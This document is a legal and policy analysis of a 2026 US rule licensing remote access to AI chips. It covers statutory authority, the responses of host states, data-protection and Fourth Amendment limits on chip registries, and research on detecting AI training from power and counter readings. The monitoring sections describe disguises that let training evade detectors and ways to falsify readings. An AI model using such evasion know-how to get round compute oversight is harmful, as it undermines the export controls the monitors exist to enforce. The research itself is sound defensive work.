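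The statute's wording also supports the government's position. Congress defined an in-country transfer as a change in an item's end use or end user, so the item does not have to move or change owners. The government is also trying to close a real gap. BIS calls the new control "a logical extension of existing controls" because a Shanghai company's Malaysian subsidiary needs a licence to receive 800 chips but could rent the same chips from a nearby company and train the same model.

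The Remote Access Security Act is weaker evidence than it looks that BIS lacks power over remote access under current law, because an agency may ask Congress to confirm a power it already has to avoid a lawsuit. The US Supreme Court warned in a 1990 pensions case that an unpassed bill is a particularly dangerous guide to the meaning of an earlier law. The bill would also reach further than the November rule, since it would let BIS regulate access without having to find that a chip has been transferred.

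These arguments work well for new shipments but less well for chips already in place. If Nvidia sells 2,000 chips to an operator knowing that 800 will serve a Chinese company, there is an export with a known end use, and BIS can rely on an ordinary reading of the act. The Malaysian operator, however, used its chips to run a rental business before the tenant asked for more, and it still does afterwards. It is odd to say that renting out the 758th chip changes its use but renting out the 757th does not. If a rental began before the rule and continues unchanged, BIS cannot easily identify any transfer.

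### American courts and conduct abroad

US courts presume that federal statutes apply only within the United States unless Congress clearly indicates otherwise. The 2018 act does so because it covers reexports and in-country transfers, which happen abroad by definition, and names foreign persons. An operator therefore could not defeat section 744.24 merely by showing that everything took place in Malaysia.

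The presumption against extraterritoriality still matters to the meaning of "transfer". In *Morrison v. National Australia Bank* (2010), the Supreme Court held that a statute that applies abroad does so only within the limits of its terms. A court could conclude that Congress extended control to foreign dealings in items but did not clearly indicate that it wanted to require licenses for a Malaysian company's services to its tenants. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) describes the rule as expanding export controls to services provided through the use of items, much as a challenger would.

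But a challenger may never get a full hearing. Most US agencies must follow the Administrative Procedure Act, under which a court can strike down a rule that is arbitrary or exceeds the agency's powers. Congress exempted the 2018 act from most of that law, including its judicial review provisions. BIS did not have to invite comments either. Companies can still bring constitutional claims or argue that an agency has acted wholly outside its authority, but the second argument rarely succeeds.

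Changji Esquel, a textile company in Xinjiang, challenged its listing after the Commerce Department put it on the Entity List in 2020 over alleged forced labour. The company argued that the 2018 act does not allow a listing for human-rights reasons. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend the listing. The company had to show that the department had plainly violated a clear command in the statute, not just offer a better reading of it. Section 744.24 would probably survive that test for new shipments and perhaps for changes of use, since BIS could rely on the act's definition of a transfer.

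If the Justice Department prosecuted a company, the company could also contest BIS's reading of the statute in its defence, and the court would have to decide what the statute means. Few operators will want to take that risk, because a Malaysian operator that won in an American court would still need Nvidia's next generation of chips, and BIS can refuse a licence for those. The dispute over BIS's authority may therefore continue for years without a judgment.

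### Protest, complaint and acceptance

The act sets out what BIS may do under American law, but it doesn't settle whether international law allows the United States to regulate a rental between two companies in Malaysia. The protective ground is the best legal basis for doing so, as it is for chip controls generally. Section 744.24 fits that ground better than a licence requirement for every chip in the world would, because it singles out large rentals to companies from embargoed countries. It is still broad, since a Chinese hospital group that wants to rent 800 chips to read X-rays needs a licence too. Its omission of data centres in the United States is also open to question, although Washington could reply that it has other legal powers over operators there.

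A host government that rejects the American claim to be able to make the rule would have to say so, as the European Community did in 1982. A government can also accept that claim but object to lost business, and Singapore's response fits mostly in this second category. On 16 November 2026, its digital and trade ministries said in a joint statement that they were studying the measure, talking to affected companies and discussing its scope with US authorities. They were also exploring "how to facilitate trusted access for Singapore companies".

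Singapore has a commercial reason to ask for a wider exemption. The Straits Times describes a two-tier market in which local operators need export licences while Amazon, Microsoft and Google do not. A wider exemption would solve that problem without changing the American claim to jurisdiction. The same day, a government spokesperson went further towards acceptance, saying that Singapore does not condone companies using their association with it to circumvent other countries' laws (Ang, 2026, *Singapore defends status as a 'trusted business hub'*). The statement supports compliance, but Singapore did not say that it would enforce the US rule or that American law properly governs rentals in Singapore.

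Singapore's home affairs ministry has also complained that the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its investigations despite repeated requests, especially concerning Super Micro. Singapore is investigating possible false declarations about server purchases under its own law.

Malaysia came closest to openly accepting the BIS rule. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reported its position on 18 November, two days after BIS released the rule. Malaysia has attracted nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, and analysts told CNA that closer scrutiny could slow the industry's growth. The government also had to consider Washington's warning that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions and a lower status under US export controls.

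Malaysian law does not impose the same duty on operators. The country's July 2025 rule on exports and transhipment does not apply to an operator that rents out chips in Johor, because no chip crosses a border. The ministry has asked Nvidia to name its Malaysian buyers, but that would not identify who rents chips from those buyers. Malaysia is telling operators to obey an American limit on rentals that it has not enacted. It may only want to protect them from losing supplies, but the more often it repeats that advice, the harder it will be for Malaysia to claim later that it rejected the American rule.

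Public reactions from Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil are harder to find, but a few weeks of silence should not be treated as consent. Under international law, silence counts as acceptance only if the circumstances called for a response and the state had a reasonable time to give one. In 1962, for example, the International Court of Justice awarded the temple of Preah Vihear to Cambodia, largely because Thai authorities had received a map in 1908 showing it on the Cambodian side and had not objected for decades. All three governments can still comment on the rule before 19 January or protest through diplomatic channels. If they do neither while their operators apply for American licences year after year, their legal position will weaken.

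China is not one of the five destinations, but most of the companies that the rule is meant to stop are Chinese. In December 2022 China requested consultations at the World Trade Organization, the first step in a trade dispute, over the chip controls that BIS had issued that October. The United States replied that national security was not a suitable subject for the organisation's dispute procedures. The November rule gives China a further argument, because it treats a tenant differently depending on where its parent company is headquartered. China also has laws that can punish companies for complying with foreign restrictions, so an operator with business in China could risk punishment there for turning away a Chinese tenant. Malaysia, Singapore and the other countries where the rentals take place have the strongest legal ground for objecting, since the United States is regulating business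 on their territory. But the two that have spoken most clearly have chosen to work with Washington.

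## Personal data and business records about chips and customers

According to National Law Review (2026), BIS expects chip sellers to keep the customer-check records they collect from data centres under the remote-access rule. Most of these records describe companies, which have no rights under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). But the GDPR covers any record that identifies a company's owners, directors or staff.

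### Which fields identify a person

A chip registry and a customer check would between them collect about seven kinds of information:

| Field | Usual status | What can change it |
|---|---|---|
| Chip serial number | Not personal | Whoever holds it can link it to one person, such as a self-employed buyer |
| Site | Not personal | The site is somebody's home |
| Registered owner | Not personal if it is a company | The owner is a sole trader, or the company's name identifies a person |
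| Beneficial owners | Personal | Nothing, since they are people by definition |
| Contact person | Personal, including a work email address | The operator gives a shared address without a name |
| Network address | Not personal for a company's server | Whoever holds it can realistically trace it to a person |
| Time of the check | Not personal by itself | It shows when an identifiable person's machine was running |

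The exception for company names comes from a 2010 case about a German farm partnership called Volker und Markus Schecke, whose subsidies the authorities had published online. The EU's Court of Justice held that a company can claim data-protection rights only to the extent that its official name identifies a person.

People keep their protection when they act for a company. In April 2025 the same court held that the name, signature and contact details of a company's representative are personal data, even if a document includes them only to show who may act for the company. An export manager who signs a form for BIS is therefore protected, although her employer is not.

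Beneficial owners are the individuals who ultimately own or control a company, often through other companies. EU anti-money-laundering law requires member states to keep registers of them. In 2022 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that had opened those registers to the general public, because anyone could use them to learn about an owner's wealth and investments. A chip registry could still hold owners' names if there were a good enough reason, but a government would struggle to justify letting everyone search it.

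### Serial numbers and coded records

A chip's serial number works much like a vehicle identification number, which identifies a vehicle rather than a person. In a 2023 dispute between car-parts dealers and the truck maker Scania, the Court of Justice held that a vehicle identification number becomes personal data for anyone who can reasonably link it to an individual owner. By the same reasoning, a chip's serial number on an invoice to a freelance programmer is personal data for the seller, while the same number in a list of 10,000 chips that Amazon owns doesn't identify any individual.

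The test comes from the *Breyer* judgment of 2016. Patrick Breyer, a German politician, had sued Germany because government websites recorded their visitors' internet addresses. The website operator could not identify visitors from these addresses alone, but their internet providers could. The court held that the addresses were personal data for the operator if it had legal means of getting the information needed to identify visitors, but not if the law prohibited identification or it took disproportionate effort.

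In September 2025 the court applied similar reasoning to coded records in *EDPS v SRB*. The Single Resolution Board, an EU agency that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from former shareholders and creditors of the Spanish bank Banco Popular. It replaced their names with codes and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte. According to the Court of Justice of the EU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal* (2025), coded data is not always personal data for everyone who holds it, because the coding may prevent a recipient from identifying anyone. The case concerned the data-protection rules for EU institutions, but the GDPR defines personal data the same way.

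An operator could use this to send a registry only serial numbers and customer codes, while keeping the key that links the codes to names. Whether the records are then anonymous for the registry depends on who runs it. A private registry with no right to the key could probably treat them as non-personal. BIS would have a weaker case for doing so, since it can demand records from American suppliers and may be able to get the missing names that way. The operator would still have its own duties, because the data remains personal for it as long as it holds the key.

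The EU may still change these rules. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed narrowing the definition of personal data as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments. The EU's two data-protection bodies urged lawmakers not to adopt that change (EDPB and EDPS, 2026). The member states agreed their own position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Lewis Silkin's *Digital Rulebook* (2026) reports that the Council would keep the existing definition and add an Article 25a, based on *EDPS v SRB*, on when coded data counts as personal.

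Critics see the new article as an indirect way to narrow the definition of personal data. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) reports their fear that user IDs and internet addresses would regularly fall outside the GDPR. If they are right, serial numbers and network addresses in a chip registry would be easier to share. The article is not yet law, so operators still have to apply the current definition as the court has interpreted it. Talks on the final text begin only once the European Parliament has a position, according to The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns*.

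### When a supplier asks who owns the customers

Suppose a Dutch operator wants to buy 1,000 more AI chips from an American supplier. To comply with the remote-access rule, the supplier uses a form to ask for the names, birth dates, home addresses and passport copies of everyone who owns shares in the operator's customers. One customer is a small design firm in Rotterdam that two sisters own equally. The operator has their names from when the firm opened its account.

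The operator needs one of the GDPR's six lawful bases to pass on the sisters' details. The EAR can't provide the most obvious one, a "legal obligation", because Article 6(3) requires the obligation to come from EU law or the law of a member state. The same limit applies to tasks in the public interest. An EU or Dutch law that required operators to keep and share the same records could provide a basis, if it was proportionate.

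The contract basis does not help much either, because it covers contracts with the person concerned, and the operator's contract is with the design firm. The sisters could consent, but each would have to do so freely and for herself, and could later withdraw her consent, so an operator can't rely on consent to run a compliance system.

The remaining legal basis is legitimate interests, which requires that the operator have a lawful interest, that the disclosure be necessary for it, and that the sisters' rights not outweigh it. The operator has a real commercial interest in buying chips, but a much weaker interest in catching smugglers for the US government. In a 2023 case between Meta and the German competition authority, the Court of Justice held that a private company cannot in principle claim a legitimate interest in sharing data with the police to fight crime, because that is unrelated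 to its business. The operator should therefore rely on its own need for supplies. A data-protection authority might accept this for a director's name that is already in a public company register, but probably not for her home address.

The GDPR also requires data minimisation, so the operator may share only the data needed for the purpose. The supplier's form covers far more than the licence test, which concerns where customers have their headquarters, who their ultimate parents are and how much computing power they use. The operator could answer that the sisters' firm has its headquarters in Rotterdam, has no parent company and rents 16 chips, none of which the supplier needs a passport to check.

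But the ownership checks also cover indirect control by persons connected with China or the other listed countries, and those persons can be individuals. The operator could check the owners itself, tell the supplier only whether it found such a connection, and send more detail only about customers for whom it did. A cautious supplier may refuse a bare "no" because it has to resolve any doubt. An auditor in the EU could then inspect the names and certify the answer without sending the file to the United States.

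An operator should also not guess an owner's background from a Chinese surname. The GDPR treats data that reveals ethnic origin as a special category, which companies may process only on a few narrow grounds. The guess also would not show whether a licence is needed, since that test concerns where a company is headquartered, not its owners' ancestry.

The operator must tell the sisters about the disclosure. If it got their details from their firm, Article 14 requires it to do so within one month of collecting them, or when it first passes the data to somebody else if that is sooner. It must name the recipients or the kinds of recipient, and say that the data will leave the EU. A privacy notice that mentions only billing would not be enough. Replacing the names with codes does not remove the duty. In *EDPS v SRB*, the Court of Justice of the EU assessed the duty to inform from the position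 of the party that collected the data, so it did not matter whether Deloitte, the recipient, could identify anyone. Because the operator relies on legitimate interests, the sisters can also object, and the operator would then have to show compelling grounds to continue.

Singapore's data-protection act largely excludes business contact information, such as a manager's name, job title and office telephone number. An operator there could pass on a contact list more easily than the Dutch operator could, though the act would still protect owners' passport details.

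### Sending the records to the United States

Even with a lawful basis, the Dutch operator needs a separate legal tool to send personal data outside the EU. For transfers to the United States, the simplest is the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. *Commission Implementing Decision EU 2023/1795* (2023) allows companies in the EU to send personal data without further authorisation to American organisations that have certified that they follow the framework's privacy principles. This is called an adequacy decision because the European Commission found the protection adequate.

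The framework is still in force, although some websites report that it has ended. The EU's General Court upheld the current decision in September 2025 (Wery, 2025, *Transfert de données personnelles vers les États-Unis*). The Court of Justice struck down the framework's two predecessors in 2015 and 2020, in cases that the Austrian activist Max Schrems had started.

The confusion mostly comes from *Trump v. Slaughter*, in which the US Supreme Court decided on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) without cause. The FTC enforces companies' promises under the framework, and the EU's adequacy decision mentions the agency's independence. Schrems's campaign group, noyb, responded with *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers* (2026). The European Data Protection Board was more restrained. In *US Supreme Court judgment Trump v. Slaughter*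 (2026), its chair, Talus, asked the Commission to assess closely whether the ruling affected the framework.

An American court cannot annul the EU's adequacy decision, which only the Commission can withdraw and only the EU's courts can strike down. Duball (2026), in *EU, US officials unmoved by litigation potentially impacting Data Privacy Framework*, reported on 19 November that the framework had more than 3,700 participants and that the Commission was still assessing the ruling. An appeal against the General Court's judgment is pending, and Schrems's team has been drafting another challenge. On 1 December, Advokatfirman Delphi's *Trump V. Slaughter* (2026) confirmed that the adequacy decision was still valid.

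If the American supplier is certified, the Dutch operator can use the framework to send it the customer file. The operator can't use the framework to send the file directly to BIS, because only organisations under the enforcement powers of the FTC or the US Department of Transportation can certify, which excludes government agencies such as BIS.

A certified company normally has to give people notice and a chance to opt out before it discloses their data to a third party, but the framework's principles allow exceptions where US law requires disclosure. A supplier that answers a binding BIS demand may therefore comply with the framework, even though the data goes to an agency that isn't certified under it. The exception is much harder to use if the supplier volunteers the whole file as a precaution.

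The sisters would have little recourse against BIS. In 2022 the US government created a Data Protection Review Court for Europeans, but Propp and Swire (2026) place it at the centre of a complaints system for signals intelligence (the interception of communications and data). A BIS audit of a supplier's records is not signals intelligence. The European Commission also relied on the Administrative Procedure Act, which allows people of any nationality to challenge unlawful agency action in court. But the 2018 export-control act is largely exempt from that law, so this remedy may be unavailable when BIS uses the records. The 2018 act does require BIS to keep licence information from the public, but this does not protect the sisters from BIS itself.

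If the supplier isn't certified, the operator can use standard contractual clauses, terms written by the European Commission that bind the recipient to protect the data. The operator must first consider whether US law would prevent the supplier from complying with them. A direct report to BIS would need another transfer mechanism, because a US agency is unlikely to sign such terms. The GDPR's exceptions for single cases, including legal claims, are poorly suited to a monthly report. The public-interest exception again requires an interest that EU or member-state law recognises, and Article 48 separately restricts compliance with foreign authorities' orders.

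### A data centre, a laboratory and a home

A location check at a hyperscale site, one of the huge data centres that companies such as Amazon and Microsoft run, usually does not reveal information about any person. The company owns the building and the thousands of chips in it, and no chip is linked to an individual. The company may still want to keep the number of chips secret from competitors.

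It is less clear whether records about a university laboratory's chips are personal data. Suppose a physics department has four AI chips and assigns them all to one professor's research group. Anyone with the department's equipment list can link the chips' serial numbers to her. Repeated checks on whether the chips are on could then reveal when her group works, and perhaps that one doctoral student runs jobs at night. The same data may not be personal for a foreign registry that has only the university's name.

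Data about a chip is closely linked to a person when the chip is in her home. Some AI chips come on cards that fit into a workstation, so a self-employed engineer could keep one in her study. A registry that lists her address and the chip's serial number contains personal data, and repeated checks on the chip show when she uses the machine.

The timing signal itself adds little to this problem. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund puts the signal's precision at about 50 miles, or 80 kilometres. A circle of that radius covers roughly 20,000 square kilometres, so a timing check alone could not locate the engineer's house, but the registry's address field does. A regime could avoid most of the problem by recording only the country for chips outside commercial data centres.

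The Center for AI Safety Action Fund also argues that operators already collect more revealing data, such as each chip's power use, and that companies would give location data to the government only if they had credible evidence of diversion or tampering. The comparison is partly fair, since power use can reveal when somebody trains a model. But operators collect that data to run their machines, whereas a location check is used to enforce a law against them. The Chip Security Act, as introduced in the House in May 2025, would also have let the Commerce Department keep a record of every covered chip's location and current user, whether or not the chip was under suspicion.

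A central record would also be a target for theft, because it could show smugglers or hostile governments where the largest clusters are. Encrypting it and splitting the key among several parties would make theft harder. It wouldn't stop misuse by staff with legitimate access, and American hacking law may not punish that. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), a police sergeant had searched a licence-plate database in return for money. The Supreme Court held that he had not broken the federal computer-fraud statute, because he was entitled to use the database, even though his purpose was improper.

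Sastry and colleagues recommended excluding small-scale computing from any oversight to limit the threat to personal privacy. This is a good rule for a registry because it would exempt engineers working at home with almost no loss of oversight. A smuggler could exploit this exemption by buying single chips under many names, but assembling 1,000 chips that way would be slow and conspicuous.

### American limits on registers

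The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution protects people against unreasonable searches and seizures by the government. It matters for a chip registry because American suppliers and operators would hold much of the data.

The closest case is *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles required hotels to record details about their guests, keep the records for 90 days and show them to the police on demand. A hotel owner who refused to show them could go to jail for up to six months. The Supreme Court voted five to four to strike down the duty to show the records, because a hotel had no chance to ask a neutral decision-maker to review a demand before being punished for refusing. Nobody disputed the duty to keep the records.

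By analogy, Congress could probably require an American data centre to keep a register of its chips and customers. If BIS demanded the register, the operator would need a chance to challenge the demand before complying, for instance by asking a court to cancel a subpoena. This safeguard is modest, because the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950) that companies cannot claim the same privacy as individuals, and that an agency may demand reports that are reasonably relevant to its lawful work. A duty to report sales regularly would therefore be easier to defend than surprise demands for a whole customer file.

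The government can avoid even this safeguard in a closely regulated industry, where owners should expect inspections without a warrant. In *Patel* the Supreme Court said its past cases had identified only four such industries: liquor, firearms, mining and car junkyards. It refused to add hotels, because running a hotel posed no clear and significant risk to public welfare.

BIS could compare AI chips to firearms, which the government also licenses because they can be dangerous in the wrong hands. The argument is reasonable for a company that exports under a licence with detailed inspection terms, but weak for an ordinary data centre in Ohio, which needs no federal licence to own chips or rent them out. Even in a closely regulated industry, inspections must be necessary, and the law must limit what inspectors may do.

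An operator's customers have less protection than the operator. In *United States v. Miller* (1976), the Supreme Court held that a bank customer could not object when the government obtained his records from the bank, because they were the bank's business records. A customer named in an operator's files is usually in the same position.

### American limits on tracking

The US Supreme Court has been stricter about tracking people. In *United States v. Jones* (2012), police attached a satellite tracker to a suspect's car without a valid warrant and followed it for 28 days. All nine justices agreed that this was a search. The majority relied on the physical intrusion on the car, while several others were more concerned about how long the surveillance lasted.

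An older case, *United States v. Karo* (1984), is a closer match for a chip with a built-in location function, because the manufacturer installs the function before the buyer owns the chip. In Karo, drug agents had a radio beeper placed in a can of ether before the suspects bought it. The court found no violation in the transfer of the can, but it held that monitoring the beeper inside a private home without a warrant was a search. A government location check on the engineer's workstation could raise the same objection, but a check on a rack in a commercial data centre probably would not.

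In *Carpenter v. United States* (2018), the FBI obtained 127 days of a suspect's mobile-phone location records from telephone companies. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that the government generally needs a warrant for such records, even though a company holds them. It reasoned that people carry their phones almost everywhere, so the records reveal their movements, friends and habits. *Carpenter* gives an American operator little help against location checks on its chips, because the location of a server rack does not track a person's movements.

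BIS could not avoid the Fourth Amendment by having Nvidia run the checks. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches because federal rules encouraged the tests and gave the government access to the results. It still upheld them as reasonable, given the danger of accidents. A mandatory location check would also have to be reasonable, and a check on chips in a data centre probably would be.

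### Foreigners and foreign companies

Most of the chips that BIS worries about are outside the United States, where these limits mostly don't apply. In 1986, American drug agents and Mexican police searched the Mexican homes of René Verdugo-Urquidez, a Mexican citizen who was then in custody in California. They had no American warrant. In *United States v. Verdugo-Urquidez* (1990), the Supreme Court held that the Fourth Amendment does not apply to a search of property that a nonresident foreigner owns in another country. In 2020, in a case about funding for health organisations, the Court held that foreign organisations operating abroad have no rights under the US Constitution.

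An operator in Johor therefore cannot rely on *Patel* to resist a BIS demand for its customer register. Nvidia could rely on *Patel* if BIS demanded the same information from its office in California, but it would be defending its own rights, not the operator's. An American company with a data centre in Johor keeps some protection. Lower courts have held that searches of American citizens' property abroad must be reasonable but don't need a warrant.

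The GDPR, by contrast, protects living people of any nationality if an operator established in the EU processes their data. A Malaysian director in the Dutch operator's customer file therefore has the same rights as the sisters in Rotterdam. If one of the sisters rented chips from the operator in Johor instead, she would usually have to rely on Malaysian law.

The least protected party is a foreign company such as that operator. It has no data-protection rights under the GDPR, which protects only individuals, and no Fourth Amendment rights, because it is foreign and abroad. Its customer list may be a trade secret and its contracts may forbid disclosure, but neither protects it well against a supplier that can refuse its next order. In the EU, a company can also invoke Article 32 of the Data Act, which restricts some foreign-government access to non-personal data. Elsewhere, its best protection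 may be a host government willing to object.

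## Looking at what runs on the chips

If the operator in Johor gives in and sends BIS its full customer list, BIS will know where the chips are, who owns them and who rents them, but not what the tenants compute. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that registries and location checks are insufficient without that information.

The November 2026 rule on remote access depends on the workload in two places. Its exception for recommender systems is based on the type of job, not the type of customer. According to Jones Day, an operator also needs a licence if a tenant that is free to rent chips for itself uses remote access to train or supply models for companies from China and the other listed countries. A Singaporean developer with no Chinese owners would pass every ownership check even if it were training a model for a client in Beijing.

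The rule does not expressly require operators to inspect workloads. The note on sellers' duties, quoted in National Law Review, calls for the data centre's checks on its customers. But the EAR defines "knowledge" broadly enough that an operator can't ignore signs of a Beijing client. This gives cautious operators a reason to look more closely at their tenants' jobs and less cautious ones a reason to see as little as possible.

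### What each level of access reveals

*Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three tasks. Compute accounting measures how much computing a chip has done. Workload classification sorts jobs into kinds, such as AI training. Detailed verification checks particular properties of a job. The table ranks the information available for these tasks, roughly from least to most revealing.

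| What the monitor sees | What it shows about the job | What it may expose about the tenant | Main legal limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power draw of a building | Whether one large, regular job dominates | When a big project starts and stops | Contract |
| Network volume | Whether chips or sites are working together | Scale, and links to other sites | Contract, trade-secret law |
| Power draw or basic counters of one chip | Whether it is probably training | Working patterns, and model design if the readings are very fast | Contract, trade-secret law |
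| Detailed performance counters | Which kinds of calculation the chip performs | Model design | Contract, trade-secret law |
| Billing and allocation records | Who used how many chips, and for how long | Budget, timing and size of a project | Contract, data protection, US rules on customer records |
| Code, data and model weights | Almost everything | Almost everything, including other people's data | All of these, plus banking and medical secrecy |

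Billing records show something that the rule's threshold does not measure. Suppose a tenant runs 800 H100s for 30 days at 40 per cent of their top speed, which is about 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. The total is

800 × 9.89 × 10¹⁴ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 8.2 × 10²³ operations

From 2023 until January 2025, a US executive order required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations. The tenant would need about ten years to reach that figure. An operator can make this estimate without opening the tenant's files, but it can't tell from the bill whether the tenant trained one model, trained fifty or ran a chatbot.

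Network volume can help fill that gap, because chips that train a model together have to exchange large amounts of data, whereas a chatbot mostly sends and receives text. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) suggests capping the connections out of small groups of chips, such as groups of 128, so that each group could run a chatbot but not efficiently join a large training run. The cap would reveal almost nothing about a tenant's work, but it would stop an Indian company from training a lawful model on 800 chips.

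The ranking is rough because a fast enough power reading can reveal more than a bill does. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) cites earlier research in which attackers used signals leaking from running systems to recover model designs, model weights and users' text. A meter that a regulator installs to protect tenants' privacy could therefore be used to steal from them. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current ten million times a second, but their classifier worked almost as well when they cut the rate by a factor of 256, so a regulator could probably record far less detail.

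### Recognising training from outside

Training an AI model repeats three steps many times. The chips run data through the model (the forward pass), calculate how the model's internal numbers contributed to the error (the backward pass) and adjust those numbers (the optimiser update). Inference, the use of a finished model, needs only the forward pass. The extra steps in training leave a pattern in the chips' power draw.

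Rahman and Tajdari looked for that pattern in the counters built into Nvidia chips. They read nine measurements every second, including power, temperature and memory use, during 1,404 runs on nine chip models. Their classifier separated training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

They then disguised training in 20 ways, for instance by mixing it with inference or making it resemble cryptocurrency mining. They tested each disguise on a classifier trained without examples of it. Detection stayed at 90 per cent or more for 15 of the 20, but accuracy on the hardest jobs was 43 to 87 per cent.

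Whoever controls the software that reports the counters can falsify the readings. A cloud operator controls this software and can use the counters to watch its tenants. In a bare-metal rental, the tenant controls it, and a dishonest operator could send a regulator old readings from an innocent job. Rahman and Tajdari's method would need protected hardware in such cases.

Gargiulo and Kulp avoided the software by clamping a probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200. They recorded 930 five-second samples of 17 language models and 25 other workloads, and identified training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy. They also detected three of four methods of disguising workloads at least 99 per cent of the time.

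The fourth disguise used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small add-on instead of the whole model, and hid the brief updates between long stretches of inference. The classifier detected it 48 to 88 per cent of the time, depending on the model. Adding a rule that detects the short dip in power during an update raised this to at least 98 per cent. The four disguises slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent, whether or not they escaped detection.

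Both classifiers learned from examples of training, so they may miss training disguised in a new way. Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the work that an operator had declared, in this case inference and idling, and flagged anything that looked different. The method flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained training, including five kinds of disguised training. It also detected all 188 training episodes hidden in a day of inference, typically within three seconds.

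The monitor raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, on one chip running a small model. At that rate, 800 chips would produce about 90 false alarms an hour, so a real monitor would have to look for alarms on many chips at once. The method also depends on an initial reference recording that contains no hidden training. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to 28 minutes of reference data, the monitor completely missed one kind of hidden training and raised no alarms on declared work. Testing the monitor later with an ordinary training job would not reveal the problem, because the monitor still flagged more than 99 per cent of undisguised training. An inspector would therefore have to supervise the first recording.

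A single meter on a building's power supply would be easier to install. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated one that takes at least two readings a second and looks for the training cycle, which repeats about once a second. It detected at least 96 per cent of undisguised training runs within five minutes, with a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent. The best disguise, which varied the amount of work in each cycle, hid training in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but the meter detected at least 87 per cent of such runs over a day. In small-scale tests, the disguise increased the computing needed to reach the same quality by 93 to 267 per cent.

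These figures come from a model of a data centre in which the main job takes 90 per cent of the peak computing power. A tenant with 800 chips in a hall of 10,000 would be much harder to detect. The meter also reacts to any job with a similar rhythm, and its readings can't show which tenant is responsible.

Scher and Thiergart expected in 2024 that classifying workloads from power use alone would be difficult against a determined state. The newer results are more encouraging, but they concern a different question from the one in the November rule. Training a model draws power in the same way whether the Singaporean developer does it for Beijing or for Paris. The experiments also did not test whether a monitor can tell a recommender system from a video generator. Power readings could expose a tenant that falsely claims to run only inference, but contracts and payments are better evidence of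 who the model is for.

### The operator's duties of confidence

An operator may be able to open a tenant's files but have no right to do so. Cloud contracts commonly allow access to customer content only to provide the service or to comply with the law. A voluntary request from BIS fits neither purpose, so the operator would need a binding order or a new contract term.

For personal data, Article 28 of the GDPR adds a duty that the operator can't simply remove with a standard contract term. An operator that processes patient records for a hospital may use them only on the hospital's documented instructions. The article makes an exception where EU or member-state law requires something else, but not where US law does. If the operator searches the records for its own export checks, the GDPR treats it as a controller for that search. The operator would then need its own lawful basis, which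 is much harder to find for health data.

Article 28 does not help a tenant that trains a model on satellite images of rice fields, because the images are not personal data, but trade-secret law may. Under a 2016 EU directive, information is a trade secret if it is not generally known, it has commercial value because it is secret, and its holder has taken reasonable steps to protect it. Unpublished code and model weights usually qualify.

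The law on power readings is less clear. The directive generally lets people learn from observing an object lawfully in their possession, unless a legal duty stops them. An operator that measures its own chips could rely on this, so a tenant that wants to keep its working patterns secret should say so in the contract. Malaysia and Singapore rely mainly on the judge-made law of confidence, which also gives the contract great weight.

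Banking and medical secrecy laws can bind the operator as well as its customer. Malaysia's Financial Services Act 2013 forbids anyone with access to information about a bank customer's affairs from disclosing it, except where the act permits. An operator that runs a bank's fraud-detection model could therefore commit a crime by showing customers' data to an American inspector. In Germany, doctors' outside service providers have been criminally liable for breaching medical secrecy since 2017. US health-privacy rules cover a cloud firm even if it stores only encrypted patient records and has no key.

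The US Stored Communications Act of 1986 also limits what American cloud firms may disclose voluntarily. It generally bars firms that offer storage or computing to the public from disclosing the contents of a customer's files without consent or legal process. They may share other customer records, such as usage logs, more freely, but may not simply hand them to a US government agency. The act's wording covers material that a computer creates by processing what a customer sent, which arguably includes a trained model.

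The act sets different conditions for different information:

- A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, length of service and means of payment.
- Detailed usage records generally require a court order tied to a criminal investigation.
- In practice, investigators need a warrant for file contents.

These limits can protect foreigners too. In 2011 a federal appeals court held that the act protected the emails of an Indian citizen whose account was with Microsoft. An American operator that wants to send usage logs to BIS without an order should therefore get its tenants' consent in the rental contract.

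### Microsoft Ireland and the CLOUD Act

In December 2013 a judge in New York issued a warrant for the emails of a Microsoft customer in a drug-trafficking investigation. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin. It argued that American prosecutors should ask the Irish government for help under the two countries' legal-assistance treaty.

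The US government replied that Microsoft's staff could retrieve the emails from an office in the United States, so no search would take place in Ireland. Microsoft argued that the relevant act was the seizure of a customer's private letters in Dublin. In 2016 the federal appeals court in New York sided with Microsoft. It applied the presumption against extraterritoriality and found no sign that Congress had meant these warrants to cover data stored abroad.

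The Supreme Court heard the government's appeal in February 2018, but Congress settled the matter before the Court ruled. The CLOUD Act, enacted on 23 March 2018, requires a provider to produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" wherever it stores the data. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the act, and the Supreme Court dismissed the old dispute as moot.

The CLOUD Act extends the geographic reach of existing orders. It doesn't let BIS watch workloads continuously, and it doesn't require a provider to collect information it would not otherwise have. If a tenant encrypts its files and keeps the key, the provider can produce only the encrypted version.

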